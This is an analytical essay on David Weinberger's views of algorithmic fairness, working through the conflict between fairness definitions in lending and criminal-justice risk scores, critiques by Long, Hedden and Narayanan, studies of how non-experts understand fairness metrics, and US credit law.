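His recent work is more about the limits of general rules. In *AIs can help humans really see the world* (2025), he lists fairness among the ideas that AI will put "in play", and hopes people will learn from AI to value particular details as well as general laws and principles. MIT Press scheduled his book on this theme, *Beautiful Particulars*, for release on 3 November 2026. The Berkman Klein Center lists morality and fairness among the book's subjects, and according to the Harvard Book Store, he argues in it that AI's success is taking people past their long reliance on laws and principles.

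This is hard to reconcile with a demand for exact definitions of fairness, because demographic parity and equal opportunity are themselves general rules. One could combine the two ideas by using the details of each situation to choose a definition. The five experts were already doing something similar when they looked for situations that suited each kind of fairness. On his website, *In Light of Ai*, Weinberger likewise asks "what type of fairness applies". But a lender that used equal opportunity for mortgages and demographic parity for car loans would still have to explain the difference to its customers, which would require a principle that covered both.

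## Does the argument hold up?

A lender has to choose among kinds of fairness only if it can't have them all. Two years before Weinberger wrote his story, researchers had proved that some kinds conflict. They did so during a dispute about software that judges use when deciding whom to jail before trial. The story alone doesn't show such a conflict, because its experts, who were still arguing at dawn, may just have needed more time.

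### Do the definitions really conflict?

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had a "high risk" label nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how they could be. Translated from reoffending to lending, her formula is:

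false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of good risks approved

Here *p* is the base rate, and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get loans.

The formula explains why the single threshold in the loan example gave men and women equal precision but different false positive rates. With precision at 80%, the false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.67, or about 25%, for men and 1 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%, for women.

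If the lender approved 67% of the women who would repay, as it does for men, and kept precision at 80%, the women's false positive rate would rise to 17%, still below the men's 25%. While the base rates differ, the lender can't equalise all three quantities unless it makes no bad loans. Base rates also differed in the Broward County data, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

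In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found the same conflict in the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, meaning that 80% of the people in each group who score 0.8 are good risks, and likewise for every other score. The second is that good risks have the same average score in each group, and the third is that bad risks do too. The loan example meets the first condition but fails the other two, because good risks average 0.67 among men and 0.56 among women, and bad risks average 0.50 and 0.44.

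A few lines of algebra show why. Call the average score of good risks *x* and the average score of bad risks *y*. If a group's scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the group's base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*). The same *x* and *y* can satisfy that equation at two different base rates only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, which means perfect prediction. Otherwise, the groups must have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

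The result applies to human judgement as much as to software. The bank manager who never explained what she meant by "fair" faced the same conflict, but nobody had her scores to check. Researchers in another field had noticed this conflict before it came up in machine learning. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, quotes Hunter and Schmidt, who wrote in 1976 that roughly these two definitions "almost invariably conflict".

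Neither proof covers Weinberger's own list, in which three experts each name a measure to equalise: approval rates, approval rates among good risks, and accuracy. In the loan example, a lender can equalise all three by approving three-quarters of the men who score 0.8, all the women who score 0.8 and one in six of the women who score 0.4. It would then approve 37.5% of each group and 50% of each group's good risks, and 62.5% of its decisions about each group would be right.

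The 50% isn't a coincidence. If *t* is the share of good risks approved, then for any group:

approval rate + accuracy = 1 + p(2t − 1)

If the left side and *t* are the same for both groups but *p* is different, *t* must be one half. To satisfy Experts #3, #4 and #5 all at once, the lender must therefore turn away half of the people who would repay, however good its system is. Tossing a coin for every applicant would also satisfy them. The experts could have agreed by morning only on a policy that none of them would want.

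Some philosophers accept the mathematics but deny that it creates a moral dilemma. Long asks readers to imagine a teacher who marks two sections of a course with the same rubric, and whose B grades are right 80% of the time in both. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in Section 1 (10%) and to 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). A student in Section 2 who wrongly got a B can complain about the grade, but Long thinks he can't complain that the teacher was unfair to his section. This seems right, since the teacher would have used the same rubric on his paper in Section 1.

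Long concludes that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, and says similar arguments apply to false negatives. If so, fairness does not require Expert #4's equal opportunity. Long wants calibrated scores and thresholds that reflect how much harm each error does. This could partly support Expert #2, because a lower threshold for women could be justified if a wrongful refusal hurts them more than it hurts men. Weinberger presented the question of whether owning a home improves women's opportunities more than men's as one that goes beyond fairness, but on Long's view it would be nearly central to fairness.

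Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Nothing about this is unfair to either room, but if Room A happens to get coins that are easier to predict, the algorithm will make fewer mistakes there. In Hedden's example, half the people in each room get heads, but the algorithm misses 10% of the heads in Room A and 40% in Room B. It violates all of the eleven statistical criteria he lists except calibration.

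According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, these criteria aren't necessary for every system but may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. The rooms have no effect on the coins, whereas being a woman can affect a mortgage applicant's work history, as Expert #2 pointed out. Hedden acknowledges this kind of difference, but he would locate the unfairness in society or in the decision, not in the prediction.

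Even calibration may guarantee less than it seems to. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) questions the common claim that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, pointing out that each person belongs to many groups. Scores might be calibrated for women but badly off for self-employed people, leaving it unclear which fact applies to a self-employed woman. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

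Weinberger's claim holds up fairly well. His experts are arguing about who should get loans, and calibrated scores don't settle where a lender should put the threshold. But he treats all five definitions as kinds of fairness that people must choose among, and Long and Hedden give good reasons to think that some of them are better used as warning signs. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, cautions that because the measures conflict, any realistic system will fail at least one of a standard set of tests. Even when the measures are used only as warning signs, somebody has to decide which failures matter in each case.

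### Is fairness the right thing to argue about?

Weinberger had heard a more basic objection before he joined PAIR, at an April 2018 talk by Harvard researcher Ben Green on the limits of "fair" algorithms in criminal justice. He posted live notes on Joho the Blog, warning that he might have paraphrased badly.

According to those notes, Green argued that risk scores narrow the focus of sentencing. Judges weigh deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people off the streets, but COMPAS predicts only reoffending, so it shifts the balance towards the last of these without public discussion. Making the score fairer would not undo this shift, and could distract people from larger reforms. Green mentioned that 71% of voters in New York supported ending pre-trial jail for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, a reform that would make the fairness of the scores irrelevant in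 those cases.

Weinberger asked whether Green meant that these tools drive out meaningful change and people shouldn't use them. "Roughly, yes," Green answered. Green was also running experiments on how people use risk scores, and Weinberger asked what would follow if the people turned out to be more racially biased than the algorithm. Green conceded that they could be. Weinberger's question was a good one, because rejecting a biased program usually means going back to a biased person. But it doesn't answer the point about reform, because the judge and the program would both decide whom to jail under the same rules.

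Green and Hu made a related criticism in 2018. They argued that researchers turn fairness into a technical criterion, meet it, and assume that they have achieved fairness in society.

Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, develops the case in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would still be an open question whether the state may jail people for crimes they haven't committed. He also describes a hiring program that gave the same video interview a much higher score when someone digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it passes bias audits, but as far as he knows they have never let independent researchers check whether it can predict who will do the job well. The coin-tossing lender similarly passes three of Weinberger's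 tests, but it is a bad lender because a coin toss can't predict who will repay.

Narayanan's other complaint is about people's ability to challenge a decision. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the government. The accused needed a way to appeal, which no comparison of error rates would have given them. Weinberger had seen this problem too. At a December 2017 talk on algorithms and bail, he asked about a defendant who feels she is being treated differently from someone else and wants to know why. The speaker replied that judges generally don't explain their decisions either.

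Weinberger's best defence is that he never claimed the buttons were enough. He noted in his explainer that social context matters too, and he opens his essay for the Harvard Business School AI Institute by saying that a focus on fairness can't cover all the ethical issues. He also wanted the people a system affects to help design it. This answers part of the objection. But in the Acme Mortgage Loans story, the company decides to have a system pick a hundred applicants before the community joins the discussion about how the system should choose. Nobody suggests offering more loans or letting rejected applicants appeal.

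Narayanan agrees with Weinberger on one point, that an algorithm requires someone to make explicit the values that officials in a traditional bureaucracy can leave unstated. But he is much less optimistic about it. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people can't rank their values in the abstract and find out what they prefer only by comparing actual policies. An organisation asked to define its goals in advance may leave the job to its programmers, who may pick whatever is easiest to build.

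Lindblom's argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that people should settle on a definition of fairness and then apply it. The argument fits the What-If Tool fairly well, because someone who presses a button and sees 175 men lose their loans is comparing policies. Narayanan himself suggests that people may have to keep discussing values while developers build and test the model.

Narayanan and Weinberger disagree more about where the discussion should take place. Narayanan's example is Amazon, which in 2016 chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in a way that left out many black residents. He thinks democratic politics should decide how far a company should go to make up for past segregation. Weinberger would include more people in the company's discussion, but the company would still convene it.

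### Do people understand the definitions?

Weinberger (2019) wrote in *How Machine Learning Pushes Us to Define Fairness* that encounters with machine learning were starting to give people "concepts, a vocabulary, and tools" for dealing with bias more precisely. Researchers can test whether people can use that vocabulary.

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested how well non-experts understand fairness rules applied to hiring. In their main survey, 349 people in the United States each read an illustrated description of one rule, without formulas, and answered questions about it. After the researchers dropped the questions that worked badly, the average score was 53%. Most of the original questions were true/false or yes/no, so a person who guessed might not have done much worse. People's confidence that they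 understood the rule was unrelated to their scores.

The hardest rule was a version of equal opportunity that compares the qualified men and women who do not get offers. Scores for it were 11 percentage points lower than for demographic parity, after allowing for education. People with a university degree scored 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. Saha and colleagues found this troubling because people with less education may be more exposed to harm from such systems. They also noted that the What-If Tool relies on equal opportunity, which Weinberger and the tool's own developers also misdescribed.

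People who understood a rule better tended to like it slightly less. The link was weak, but it fits Weinberger's view that a close look at any definition reveals an unpleasant trade-off.

People do much better with time and help. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, gave 30 people without AI expertise individual sessions of nearly two hours. Each used a program that showed how a model had rated 200 people's credit, while a researcher answered questions. Participants chose which characteristics to protect, picked a fairness measure for each, and said how large a gap they would tolerate. Their choices went well beyond sex and age to characteristics that the law doesn't protect. They used different measures for different characteristics, and often set stricter limits than experts do. Some invented their own measures.

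This is good evidence that ordinary people can do what Weinberger asks, though 29 of the 30 participants had a university degree and most were under 30. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, because each person worked alone and didn't have to persuade anyone. The researchers also left four participants out of the analysis, and part of the data from three more, because these participants wanted to discuss what information the model should use rather than its results. The three whose data was partly excluded thought, like Expert #1, that the model should ignore certain characteristics. So even in a study designed around comparing outcomes, nearly a quarter of the participants at some point wanted to discuss something else.

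What people know about the groups also affects which definition they prefer. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, a 2026 study with 85 participants, people favoured models that were equally accurate for each group when they had no information about differences between the groups, or when the groups did not differ. Otherwise, their judgements depended on how large the differences were and what they thought had caused them. The fairness buttons show the size of a gap but not its cause, so citizens using the tool would also need a historian or an economist to help explain it.

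*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. That is encouraging, but researchers have to choose a measure of fairness before they can find that decisions became fairer, and Weinberger was asking how people should make that choice.

Experts don't seem to deliberate as much as Weinberger hoped. Luo and colleagues' review of earlier research describes specialists who choose measures that are popular and easy to apply, reuse the ones from their last project, or take them from their organisation's standard set. The vocabulary of fairness has grown a great deal since 2018, and researchers have proposed 109 measures, yet nearly half of the studies on reducing unfairness use just one.

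### Is the lender free to choose?

An American lender that used Expert #2's separate thresholds for men and women would almost certainly break the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by sex in any part of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements the act, bars them from considering sex in any system for judging creditworthiness. The Fair Housing Act also prohibits sex discrimination in home loans.

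Like Expert #2's proposal, the buttons for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy set separate thresholds, so a lender couldn't lawfully use them to decide on mortgages either. Raghavan makes the more general point that legal pressure against using people's group membership makes it harder to equalise error rates. Expert #1's single threshold is the only one of the five answers that a lender could safely adopt as it stands. Weinberger's explainer doesn't mention these legal limits.

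Regulation B has long had an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer credit to a disadvantaged group under a written plan. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed to stop for-profit lenders from using sex or race to decide who qualifies for these programmes. It also proposed to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, which is when a neutral rule harms one group more than others without good reason. An executive order in April 2025 had already directed federal agencies to move away from enforcing disparate-impact rules. A lender considering such a programme would need to check the regulation's current text.

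The two changes have a similar effect. The exception gave lenders a lawful way to treat women differently on purpose, and disparate-impact rules gave them a reason to look for unintended gaps. Without either, mortgage lenders could still compare approval rates for men and women, since they have to ask for applicants' sex for monitoring purposes, but they would have less reason under federal credit law to act on what they found.

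A lender would still have choices to make, mostly earlier in the process. It could decide what the system should predict, whether to count a gap in someone's work history, which of several equally accurate models to use, and how to reach people who don't usually apply. Weinberger's Acme essay is a better guide to these choices than his explainer, because several of Acme's options, such as accepting more risk on small loans for first-time buyers, don't require a separate rule for women.

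### What about language models?

The five definitions were made for systems that sort people into two groups. They still apply if a bank has a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mark loan applications "approve" or "deny". But the same model might answer a customer who asks whether it is worth applying. That answer has no threshold to adjust, and the bank may never learn whether the customer would have repaid.

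Someone could ask the question twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compare the replies. If the reply to the woman's name contained an extra warning about debt, the tester would have to decide whether that was unfair, helpful or just chance. Repeating the test many times could rule out chance. Whether the warning is unfair or helpful depends on what customers are owed, and the tester would face a different version of that question for every other task the model does.
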